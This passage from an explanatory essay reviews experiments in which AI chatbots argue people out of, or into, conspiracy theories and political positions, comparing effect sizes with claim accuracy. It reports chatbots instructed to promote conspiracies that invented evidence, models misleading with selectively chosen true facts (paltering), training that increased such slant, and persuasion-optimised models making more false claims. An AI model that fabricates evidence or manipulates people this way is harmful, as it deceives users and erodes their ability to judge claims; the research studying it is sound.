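As in the congestion-charge example, d depends on which spread researchers divide by. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or above could take part, so the starting ratings were bunched together, with a standard deviation of 15.6. After the conversation, the standard deviation was 24.6, because some people had moved a long way and others not at all. Dividing the 10.9-point fall by the starting standard deviation gives d = 0.70, and dividing it by the later one gives d = 0.44. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the two, which gives 0.54. In points, the fall is close to the 10-point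 average in the large study of political attitudes that Simon describes, so debunking effects look so large partly because all the participants were believers.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second study had 903 participants and used the newer model GPT-5.2. One group had the usual dialogue. Another group received a single message instead of a conversation. The model wrote each message in answer to the participant's particular theory, and participants could not reply. A control group talked with the chatbot about firefighters, the American medical system or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

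| Condition | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) | Started above the midpoint and ended below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Belief fell so little after the unrelated chat that regression to the mean can explain only a small part of the other two results. The researchers estimated that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A back-and-forth may add something, but most of the change did not require building rapport over several turns or gradually wearing down objections.

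More people dropped out of the dialogue (5.1%) than out of the single message (0.8%). If the people who left were those the chatbot had annoyed, the dialogue would look more effective than it was. Costello and colleagues therefore counted every dropout as having no change in belief. The dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the single message lowered it by 10.3 points more than the unrelated chat.

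### What the chatbot wrote

To see what the instructions had changed, Costello and colleagues had a language model rate the chatbot's opening message in each conversation of the first study on 16 strategies, such as citing credible sources, building rapport or telling stories. They then combined the strategies into five groups. Compared with the baseline, the No Facts chatbot scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors. It also relied more on emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 11 September. In 19%, it suggested that the theory might burden the believer or hurt those people.

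Asking someone to sympathise with victims is not manipulative in itself, but suggesting that a person's belief hurts the bereaved comes close to an appeal to guilt, one of the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. The version of the chatbot that relied most on emotion was also the least persuasive, so someone who judged the eight versions by effect size alone would have suspected the wrong ones of manipulation.

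In these conversations, belief fell more when the opening message scored higher on facts and evidence (4.9 points for each standard deviation) or on sources and experts (3.2 points). Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. The Just-the-Facts chatbot scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport than the baseline but reduced belief about as much.

These figures are weaker evidence than the comparisons between conditions, because nobody assigned the strategies at random. The chatbot's strategy depended on what each participant had written. Someone who gave definite reasons for a theory that is easy to refute was likely to get a reply full of facts, and might have been easier to persuade anyway. The researchers also chose these analyses after collecting the data, and used language models for the coding.

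Another analysis split the messages into individual claims, more than 30,000 in the first study. Specific empirical claims, such as that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out, made up 47.6% of the baseline chatbot's claims and 9.9% of the No Facts chatbot's. The No Facts chatbot made 0.7 such claims per conversation, compared with about 13 for the others. So the model largely followed the instructions that defined the experimental conditions.

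Participants whose belief had fallen most often said they were persuaded by the facts, evidence and logic that the chatbot had tailored to their case. Far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not fallen complained of weak evidence or a lack of depth, and some thought the chatbot was biased.

The explanations fit the experiment, but they can't show that the persuasion was fair. The researchers asked what was persuasive about the chatbot's comments, which invites an answer about content. Someone the chatbot had deceived would also have credited the evidence.

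### What the loss of the facts shows

In the randomised comparison, most of the effect disappeared when the chatbot was not allowed to use evidence or reasoned argument, and no other change reduced it nearly as much. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the chatbot charmed or tricked people into giving up their theories by means largely unrelated to what it told them about those theories.

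After allowing for differences in starting belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that No Facts was 7.2 points less effective than the baseline, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 11.4. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the baseline condition, so the loss could be anywhere from about a quarter of the effect to all of it. The first study also had no control group, so some of the 3.8-point fall in the No Facts condition may be regression to the mean. The rest might come from an AI telling participants that the theory was false.

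The instruction removed specific details, citations and reasoning together, and the chatbot used stories and emotional appeals instead. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that "facts" here means several related properties. The experiment cannot show whether a chatbot that reasoned well without statistics would do as well as the baseline, or whether citations matter because people check them or because they look impressive.

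The other comparisons could easily have missed a moderate difference, because each had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. For example, telling participants the chatbot's aim might have reduced the effect by as much as six points or increased it by as much as two and a half. The researchers still found positive evidence that these ingredients made little difference. Their Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, were between about 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 in favour of no difference. They also estimated a chance of 97% or more that each variant kept at least half the baseline effect. This is enough to conclude that none of these ingredients was individually necessary for a large effect, but not that concealment or warmth contributed nothing.

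The most important limit of this experiment for the question of manipulation is that its "facts" are statements presented as facts, whether or not they are true. The coders sorted claims by type, and a false claim about the temperature of burning jet fuel is as specific and empirical as a true one. If people respond to what looks like good evidence, a chatbot that invents its evidence might persuade them just as well, which is why researchers went on to have a similar chatbot argue for conspiracy theories. The 2024 fact-check is reassuring about GPT-4 Turbo's claims in those conversations, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's claims two years later were accurate.

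True facts can also mislead when someone selects them to make a case, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Even the Just-the-Facts chatbot had instructions to supply counterarguments. This hardly matters for the Moon landing, because an honest survey of the evidence would support the same conclusion. It matters more for theories that are partly true and for recent events that nobody knows much about yet. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a later version of the chatbot that discussed the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 within days or weeks of the events. It had instructions to admit when there was too little information to draw a conclusion and to send people to credible sources. These safeguards on how it argues would be worth having even if they made it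 less persuasive.

It is also hard to say how far the participants weighed the evidence. Nobody can check a dozen specific claims during a short conversation, so they must have taken most of them on trust, as people do when they read an encyclopaedia or consult a doctor. That is reasonable if the source is reliable, but it means that the fairness of the persuasion depends on the accuracy of claims that the listener mostly cannot test.

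By one standard, the participants changed their minds too little. They began about 80% confident in their theories, many of which are almost certainly false, and finished the baseline conversation about 70% confident. A rational person who started at 80% and saw conclusive evidence against their theory would have dropped close to zero. We do not know how strong the evidence each person saw was, but a shift of this size gives no reason to think that the chatbot pushed people further than the facts could justify.

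### Who people think is talking

If participants had taken the chatbot's claims on trust, their faith in computers might have persuaded them. Some research suggests that people consider machines more objective than other people. The chatbot's facts would then have mattered mostly because they made it seem authoritative.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, studied 955 people who each named a conspiracy theory or another belief that lacks good evidence. All of them talked with an AI, but some thought they were talking with a human expert. Those people changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI.

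This experiment helps separate effect size from deception. Two groups had the same kind of conversation and changed their beliefs by similar amounts, but the researchers had misled one group about who it was talking to. A reader could not tell from the average changes alone which group had been misled.

The conversations had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, with 2,594 participants who had rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. But the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Boissin and colleagues' result does not show how persuasive the same arguments would be if they seemed to come from a stranger with no apparent expertise, because a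 human expert is also an authority. Costello and colleagues think that people could be similarly effective debunkers if they could supply comparable evidence.

In data from the 2024 study, the chatbot's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation higher that people scored on open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them. One would expect this if the chatbot engaged people's reasoning. But participants filled in the questionnaire on open-minded thinking about twelve days after the conversation, and those the chatbot had persuaded may have come to think of themselves as more open-minded.

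### Reading the transcripts

Wardle and her colleagues, who study communication, think that experiments like these cannot explain why the chatbot works. Their evidence comes from a close reading of the 2024 study's public transcripts, in which the chatbot wrote about 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions. They published this reading separately in 2026, with Brown as first author. They ask whether the treatment was the instructions, the model, or the conversation, which each participant helped to shape and which was different every time.

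They found that the chatbot, without being told to, often used the techniques of motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor asks open questions and affirms, reflects back and sums up what the client says. A critic could see this as soft manipulation that a fact-check would miss, since participants who feel understood may be less wary. They also argue that people's ideas about what a chatbot is, and whose interests it serves, shape how they receive its arguments, and that researchers who don't measure those ideas may overestimate the effect of the arguments.

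*Just the Facts* partly answers this. The chatbot did use counselling techniques, but they don't seem to have been what changed people's beliefs. It was as effective when it showed much less rapport, and a single message leaves no room for listening to the participant's replies. Random assignment also deals with some of the variety among conversations, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect that the instructions and the model together have on a group of people. Wardle and her colleagues are right that this average doesn't show what happened in any one exchange.

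The transcripts also show that some of the people the chatbot failed to convince thought it naive for taking official sources at their word. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," and another called it a "pile of wires and electrical impulses" and told it to take a hike. Wardle and her colleagues worry that such people may have left with their belief stronger, or with a lasting suspicion of AI models in general.

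In the first study of *Just the Facts*, leaving out the No Facts condition, 474 of the 1,058 people who explained their reaction rated their belief the same or higher after talking to the chatbot. The average fall of about 11 points therefore combines large changes with no change. It is not clear that the conversation strengthened anyone's belief, because a few ratings will rise by chance and researchers still dispute how often corrections backfire, but the average fall doesn't rule it out.

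Costello has also read the conversations, and they made him less sceptical of his own result. Neuroscience News quotes him as saying that the chatbot responded in every round with a page-long, highly detailed account of why the theory was false. His reading is compatible with that of Wardle and her colleagues, because he was looking for what had persuaded people and they were mostly looking at the people who had resisted.

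### A chatbot built to change minds

Another objection would hold even if every claim the chatbot made were true, because someone decided that these people's beliefs should change and built a machine to change them. Wardle and her colleagues point out that, at a time when trust in science is low, it would be easy to write a headline about researchers who "persuade" people out of their worldview. They want an independent board to consider whether it is ethical to try to persuade people on a given topic at all.

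Researchers secretly released chatbots on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to see whether the bots could change users' opinions. They did this without the forum's permission and against its rules. The University of Zurich condemned the experiment.

The DebunkBot experiments were different because participants had agreed to take part in a study and, in 2024, knew they were talking with an AI. But they had not agreed to have a machine argue them out of a belief, and the word "neutral" would have led them to expect something else. On the hidden-influence account, this is a fair criticism of the procedure even if the chatbot's claims were accurate. On Noggle's account, it matters less, as long as participants left with beliefs that fit the evidence better than their earlier ones.

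One reply is that the aim is legitimate because there is nothing wrong with wanting people to stop believing something false. That is plausible for the belief that the Moon landing was faked, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of what is false, and whoever sets up the next chatbot will rely on their own. The ablations support a better reply. Participants' beliefs changed about as much when they knew the chatbot's aim beforehand, and also when the chatbot was instructed only to inform them. Debunkers could therefore drop either the concealment or the goal of persuading without losing any effect that these experiments could detect. Costello and colleagues did not test both changes together.

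## The same chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories

A chatbot that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory might also be able to argue people into one. Costello and colleagues tested this in 2026, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. They called arguing against a conspiracy theory "debunking" and arguing for one "bunking".

The participants in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* already believed their theories, so their ratings had little room to rise. For the new experiments, the researchers recruited undecided people. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking with an AI and were warned in the consent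 form that what they read might not be accurate. In the first three experiments, conversations typically lasted five to six minutes.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with few safeguards. The chatbot was instructed to argue either for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). The instructions were otherwise the same, and they allowed it to make up evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically significantly different.

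### What reversing the side measures

Reversing the assigned side separates two things that a debunking experiment mixes together. Suppose the chatbot can move people by A points whichever side it takes, and that having the truth on its side adds T points while arguing against the truth costs it T points. Then

debunking effect = A + T

bunking effect = A − T

Here A is (12.1 + 13.6) ÷ 2, or about 12.9 points, and T is (12.1 − 13.6) ÷ 2, or about −0.8. On these figures, almost all of the chatbot's persuasive effect came from something other than being right.

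The calculation treats every conspiracy theory as false, but participants often chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists have not settled. The experiments also had no control group. If spending five minutes on a theory raises everyone's rating by two points whatever the chatbot argues, the real effects were 11.6 points for bunking and 14.1 for debunking, and T becomes positive. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups stays the same, because a shared shift cancels out. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how far the chatbot could move people than of whether the truth gave it a small advantage.

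Calibrated listeners who knew that the chatbot's side had been chosen at random, and which side it was, would not have changed their beliefs on average. The ratings don't show why these people changed theirs.

### Checking the claims

The researchers used two AI models to check what the chatbot had told people. A small version of GPT-5 split each reply into separate factual claims, kept those specific enough to verify, and sorted them by the side they supported. Then Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted anything below 40 as false. They checked 95,707 claims this way over the first three experiments.

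In the first experiment, 26.5% of the claims made for conspiracy theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims made against them. The chatbot arguing for the theories made false claims at more than twice the rate, but its effect was only about 12% larger. The two effect sizes alone would not show which chatbot made false claims more often.

The debunking chatbot also made false claims. A typical conversation contained 10 to 20 checkable claims on the assigned side, so at these rates people heard three to five false claims from the bunking chatbot and one or two from the debunking chatbot. The professional fact-checker in the 2024 study had found none. Permission to make things up probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though they also used different models and different methods of checking. The debunking chatbot's arguments were still mostly honest and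 the bunking chatbot's much less so, and both changed people's beliefs substantially. False claims are common in political persuasion too, where *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) rated 19% of claims as mostly inaccurate.

Automated fact-checking can cover tens of thousands of claims, but a model that searches the web relies largely on published sources, which conspiracy theories usually contradict. This produces the right answer about the Moon landing, but on an unsettled question the model may mark a claim as false only because most published accounts reject it. That would exaggerate the gap in accuracy between arguing for and against conspiracy theories. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the researchers had told the chatbot that it could invent evidence.

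### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's, and thought it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking. These ratings would therefore have been a poor way to tell which chatbot was misleading people, and a company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would have preferred the one that lied more.

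There are ordinary reasons for this. People who half believe a theory may enjoy being told they were right to suspect it, and invented evidence is nearly always new to the listener. A friendly manner may also help. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

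*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also varied which side the chatbot argued, but used questions with known answers. Students answered 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which had been told to argue for a particular answer. When it disagreed with them on a question they felt unsure about, it persuaded them of a false answer 82% of the time and a true one 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

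True answers did have an advantage when students started out confident. In students' first conversations, which were about questions they had felt sure of, the assistant succeeded 84% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 57% when arguing for a false one, according to an exploratory analysis that pooled two experiments. People who know something about a question can test an argument against what they know. The conspiracy experiments deliberately recruited undecided people, with whom the truth was least likely to have an advantage. Committed sceptics might have been much harder to persuade of a conspiracy theory.

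The students were also poor at recognising deception. Some had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in each of its first four conversations, and they learned the correct answer after each one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the likelihood that it had made mistakes at 5.7 and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They knew that it was unreliable but not whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them, which matters because an honest mistake is not manipulation.

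This research also makes Stafford's view that people would stop trusting chatbots that spread lies look too hopeful. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had the assistant give four wrong answers and then argue against a correct answer that the student was confident about. The assistant changed the minds of 21% of the students who had learned the correct answers along the way, and 48% of those who had not. People can learn to distrust a chatbot, but usually only if someone tells them when it is wrong, which nobody does for most conspiracy theories.

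### An instruction to be accurate

In the third conspiracy experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. They told it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The average truth rating of its claims rose to about 90 out of 100, whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theory.

| Chatbot's task | Fall or rise in belief when it could invent evidence (first experiment) | Fall or rise when it had to be accurate (third experiment) | Share of the effect that survived |
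|---|---|---|---|
| Bunking | 13.6 points | about 4.6 points | 34% |
| Debunking | 12.1 points | about 11 points | 91% |

With the instruction, the bunking effect fell by about two-thirds, while nearly all of the debunking effect remained. This is evidence about how the chatbot persuaded people, because the instruction changed its methods and not the listeners. The instruction in effect removed the invented evidence, which bunking seems to have depended on heavily. The 11.8% of debunking claims that were false in the first experiment seem to have been largely unnecessary.

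The first and third experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, so the second is a fairer comparison with the third. It used the same standard model as the third but allowed it to invent evidence, and bunking and debunking again had large and similar effects. The bunking effect was clearly smaller in the third experiment than in the other two. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the experiments, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average. If younger people were simply harder to persuade, debunking should have become weaker too, but it didn't. The researchers label all their analyses of the third experiment as exploratory.

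The instruction also changed how often the chatbot did its job. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it didn't really argue for the theory. Often it began on the assigned side and then argued itself round to the opposite one as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. If x is the average rise in the others, then

0.85 × x − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.6

which makes x about 8. So, of the nine points that bunking lost, roughly three came from conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue its side, and the other six from its arguments being less persuasive when it tried. The researchers also compared the conversations in which it did try with debunking conversations about theories it would have been willing to promote. Bunking was 3.2 points less effective, but the plausible range ran from about 0.2 to 6.1. The truth had an advantage there, but perhaps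 a very small one.

### Misleading people with true statements

The rise of about 8 points suggests that fact-checking won't settle which chatbots manipulate people. The chatbot's claims were nearly all accurate, and it still moved undecided people towards conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, the chatbot was allowed to lie, but arguing for conspiracy theories also worked in conversations with few falsehoods. Belief rose by 13.4 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, about as much as in the experiment as a whole.

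Psychologists use the term paltering for giving a false impression with true statements. A chatbot could say, accurately, that a witness changed her story, that officials destroyed a file and that a suspect had once worked for the government, and leave the listener to infer a conspiracy. A fact-checker who rated each statement separately would rate all three as true.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured this kind of slant. It used 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave each model six true facts, three in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one as an employee whose institution wanted a particular decision. Across 12 model set-ups, models given an institutional goal rarely left facts out, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and describe the unfavourable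 ones more gently, for example by calling a maximum cost "just $8,900", a figure that would pass a fact-check.

Giannouris and colleagues compared texts and did not test whether the slanted summaries changed anyone's decision. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) did look at decisions. After a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of its answers, the loss to users associated with paltering nearly doubled. Paltering and unverified claims had been about equally harmful before the training, but paltering was more harmful afterward. Training a model to please its users may therefore encourage the kind of dishonesty they find hardest to catch.

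To detect paltering, or misleading people with true statements, a researcher has to compare what a whole conversation leads the listener to conclude with what someone who knew all the relevant facts would conclude. Automated fact-checking cannot do this because it checks claims one at a time. Having the chatbot argue both sides of the same question is a partial substitute. If it can move people substantially in both directions using only accurate claims, then either it is choosing facts that mislead people on at least one side, or the evidence is so balanced that both cases sound good.

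### Who moved, and for how long

Debunking and bunking had similar average effects, but debunking produced more large shifts. In the debunking condition, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking condition. If the same shares applied to the first experiment, these large shifts accounted for at least 6.4 of debunking's 12.1 points (16% of 40), but possibly for only 2.8 of bunking's 13.6. Bunking instead moved more people a moderate distance. This fits the idea that a good refutation can disprove a theory while suggestive evidence can only make it more plausible, but the researchers say the idea needs further testing.

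These shares provide real numbers for the comparison between a large effect and a positive medical test. Suppose someone was equally likely to meet either chatbot, and we know only that their belief shifted by at least 40 points. The odds that they met the bunking chatbot are 7 to 16, so the probability falls from 50% to 30%. Among these undecided people, a very large shift was evidence that the person had not met the more dishonest chatbot.

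After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have lied to them. A second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation, then corrected the false claims. Belief typically fell below where it had started. This is reassuring about the harm to participants, though someone who talks to such a chatbot outside a study is unlikely to get a correction within minutes. The drop also suggests that much of the effect depended on claims that people gave up once they knew the claims were false. But the correction was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI, and it came with a warning from the researchers, so it might have lowered belief even in people who had heard nothing false.

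The fourth experiment used four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Before and after the conversation, its 1,272 participants imagined writing a public post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a large effect on what people would post, while bunking had little. People may be embarrassed to promote a conspiracy theory in public even when they believe it a bit more than before. If the experiment had measured only posts, the chatbots would have seemed much better at spreading accurate beliefs, but private belief showed no consistent difference between debunking and bunking.

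GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, although it received the same instructions as the other models. Its debunking in *Just the Facts* showed that it can persuade, so a low bunking effect for GPT-5.2 reflects its refusals rather than a lack of persuasive ability. The refusals also affect the result on social media posts, because the main analysis included everyone assigned to bunking, about a quarter of whom had talked with GPT-5.2.

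### Where the verdict on manipulation comes from

The bunking chatbot in the first experiment can fairly be called manipulative, but not because it moved people 13.6 points towards conspiracy theories. Debunking moved people 12.1 points, and few of those who would call the first chatbot manipulative would say the same of the second on that evidence. The charge is fair because the bunking chatbot was allowed to invent evidence, a quarter of its claims were false, and its effect fell by two-thirds when it had to be accurate. The invented evidence would still have been an attempt to deceive people if belief had risen by only two points.

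Whether a chatbot left people with better or worse beliefs does not by itself show whether it manipulated them. The direction of the shift matters for harm, and it matters on Noggle's account, which looks for the mistake that the influence induces. But an honest advocate can leave people with a false belief when the available evidence is misleading. And if the debunking chatbot invented a laboratory report to talk a participant out of a false theory, the participant would hold a more accurate belief but would still have been deceived.

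The debunking chatbot's effect as a whole did not depend on false claims, because nearly all of it remained when the chatbot was instructed to be accurate. That is good evidence that debunking, in general, does not have to deceive people to work. But it doesn't excuse the false claims in the first experiment, or show that no participant changed their mind because of one. The hidden-influence objection to the 2024 study also applies to both chatbots, if participants could not easily tell that the AI assistant was instructed to push them one way.

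The accuracy-constrained bunking chatbot is the hardest case. It told people very little that was false, but it was instructed to make a conspiracy theory convincing, and it did so partly by choosing facts that suggested more than they proved. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the model features that contribute to manipulation. On that view, this chatbot manipulated people even though it moved them only 4.6 points. The debunking chatbot, also instructed to be accurate, moved people more than twice as far.

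## Political persuasion: more claims, less accuracy

Most conspiracy theories are false, so researchers can at least ask whether a conversation about one left people closer to the truth. They can seldom do this with political questions. If a chatbot moves a woman's support for raising Britain's minimum wage from 40 to 55, no fact-checker can say which rating is correct, because that depends partly on her values. But many of the claims that moved her can be fact-checked. Whether the chatbot influenced her fairly therefore depends on what it told her and whether she was able to weigh it.

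Two large studies published in December 2025, by overlapping teams, measured both how far people's opinions moved and how accurate the chatbots' claims were.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, is the study of more than 42,000 people that Simon describes. Press reports usually say it had nearly 77,000 participants, but 42,357 people provided 76,977 sets of answers over three experiments, so that figure counts some people more than once. Each person talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions that the researchers had balanced between left and right. The researchers also varied the model's training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

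| What changed | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-source models) | +2.3 |
| The same procedure with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Extra training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (could be zero) |
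| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 |

The second model in the third row had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn it chose among at least 12 drafts based on this prediction, so an honest draft had no advantage over a misleading one with the same predicted shift.

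Studying people to find the right psychological approach did little to make the AI more persuasive, though people who worry about AI manipulation often imagine it working this way. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Personal information helped a little, but no method of using it added as much as one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

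The instruction to use facts was the most persuasive, and it also led the models to make the most checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in the persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, so some of this association may come from other things the instructions changed, such as how confident or well organised the messages were.

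### The cost in accuracy

An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). Most claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. But the instruction that made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o most persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

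The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. A conversation would contain 22.5 checkable claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. The persuasive effect would be only about two-thirds larger, so it is a very poor measure of how much misinformation people received.

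More persuasive models weren't always less accurate. When the researchers gave open-source models the same general training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The extra training on successful conversations hardly changed persuasiveness but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points.

### Did the inaccurate claims do the persuading?

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that inaccuracy is a side effect of asking for so many claims. A chatbot that has to produce a million facts will "run out of good ones", he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. On this view, false claims are no more convincing than true ones, and the model makes them only because it runs short of true ones.

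In one condition of the *Science* study, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Telling the model to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if each false claim added 0.6 points to the persuasive effect and each true one added 0.3, replacing half a true claim with a false one would produce an expected gain of 0.15 points, far too small for the experiment to detect. The result does show that telling a model to lie is a poor way to make it more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive the lies are.

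The second test compared all the experimental conditions by fitting an equation of this form:

average opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

An accurate claim adds b points and an inaccurate one adds b + c. The estimate of c was not reliably above zero in any of the three experiments, so inaccurate claims did not seem to add more than accurate ones.

The inaccurate claims may still have added to the persuasive effect. If c is zero, a false claim persuades as well as a true one. At 0.30 points each, the seven or so inaccurate claims in a maximally persuasive conversation would contribute about two of its 15.9 points. This estimate is rough, and a chatbot that dropped its false claims might have replaced them with true ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in *AI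 out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the current version of the study of debaters and canvassers.

Political persuasion seems to depend less on falsehood than arguing for conspiracy theories did. The chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories lost about two-thirds of its effect when it had to be accurate, probably because there is little true evidence for most of them. On policy questions, there is usually something true to say for either side. The accuracy figures are still evidence of a problem, since people accepted false claims as reasons, but most of the persuasive effect would probably remain without those claims.

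It is harder to say whether those false claims amount to deception. The instruction to use facts specified high-quality ones, so nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Stafford compares its behaviour to bullshit in the philosophical sense of speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A developer who keeps selecting for persuasion after seeing accuracy fall is harder to excuse than one who hasn't checked. In either case, the grounds for complaint are the false claims and what the developer knew about them, regardless of how large the persuasive effect is.

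### Voters in three countries

The American election results that Vanguard reported come from the second study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University account of both studies, gives the main figures. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

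As with conspiracy theories, the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary, that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers coded. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less common and less effective.

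In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, even though every chatbot was told to stick to the facts. Rand thinks the models were probably reproducing a pattern in their training data, since studies have found right-leaning content online to be less accurate on average. Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference, which matters because an AI fact-checker might share the biases of the sources it consults.

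In the American results, the pro-Harris chatbot was more accurate than the pro-Trump one and had the larger effect, so guessing accuracy from effect size would probably have given the wrong answer. The comparison is imperfect because the two chatbots were trying to persuade different voters. Voters' prior knowledge is also a more ordinary explanation than dishonesty for the difference between countries. Earlier campaign research cited in the *Science* study found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about, and most Americans already knew a lot about Trump in 2024. Vargiu and Nai report effects of more than ten points in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

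### Better than champion debaters

Both studies compared chatbots with a control condition or with each other, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared them with people who are good at persuasion. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, which the debaters had chosen themselves. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

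| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

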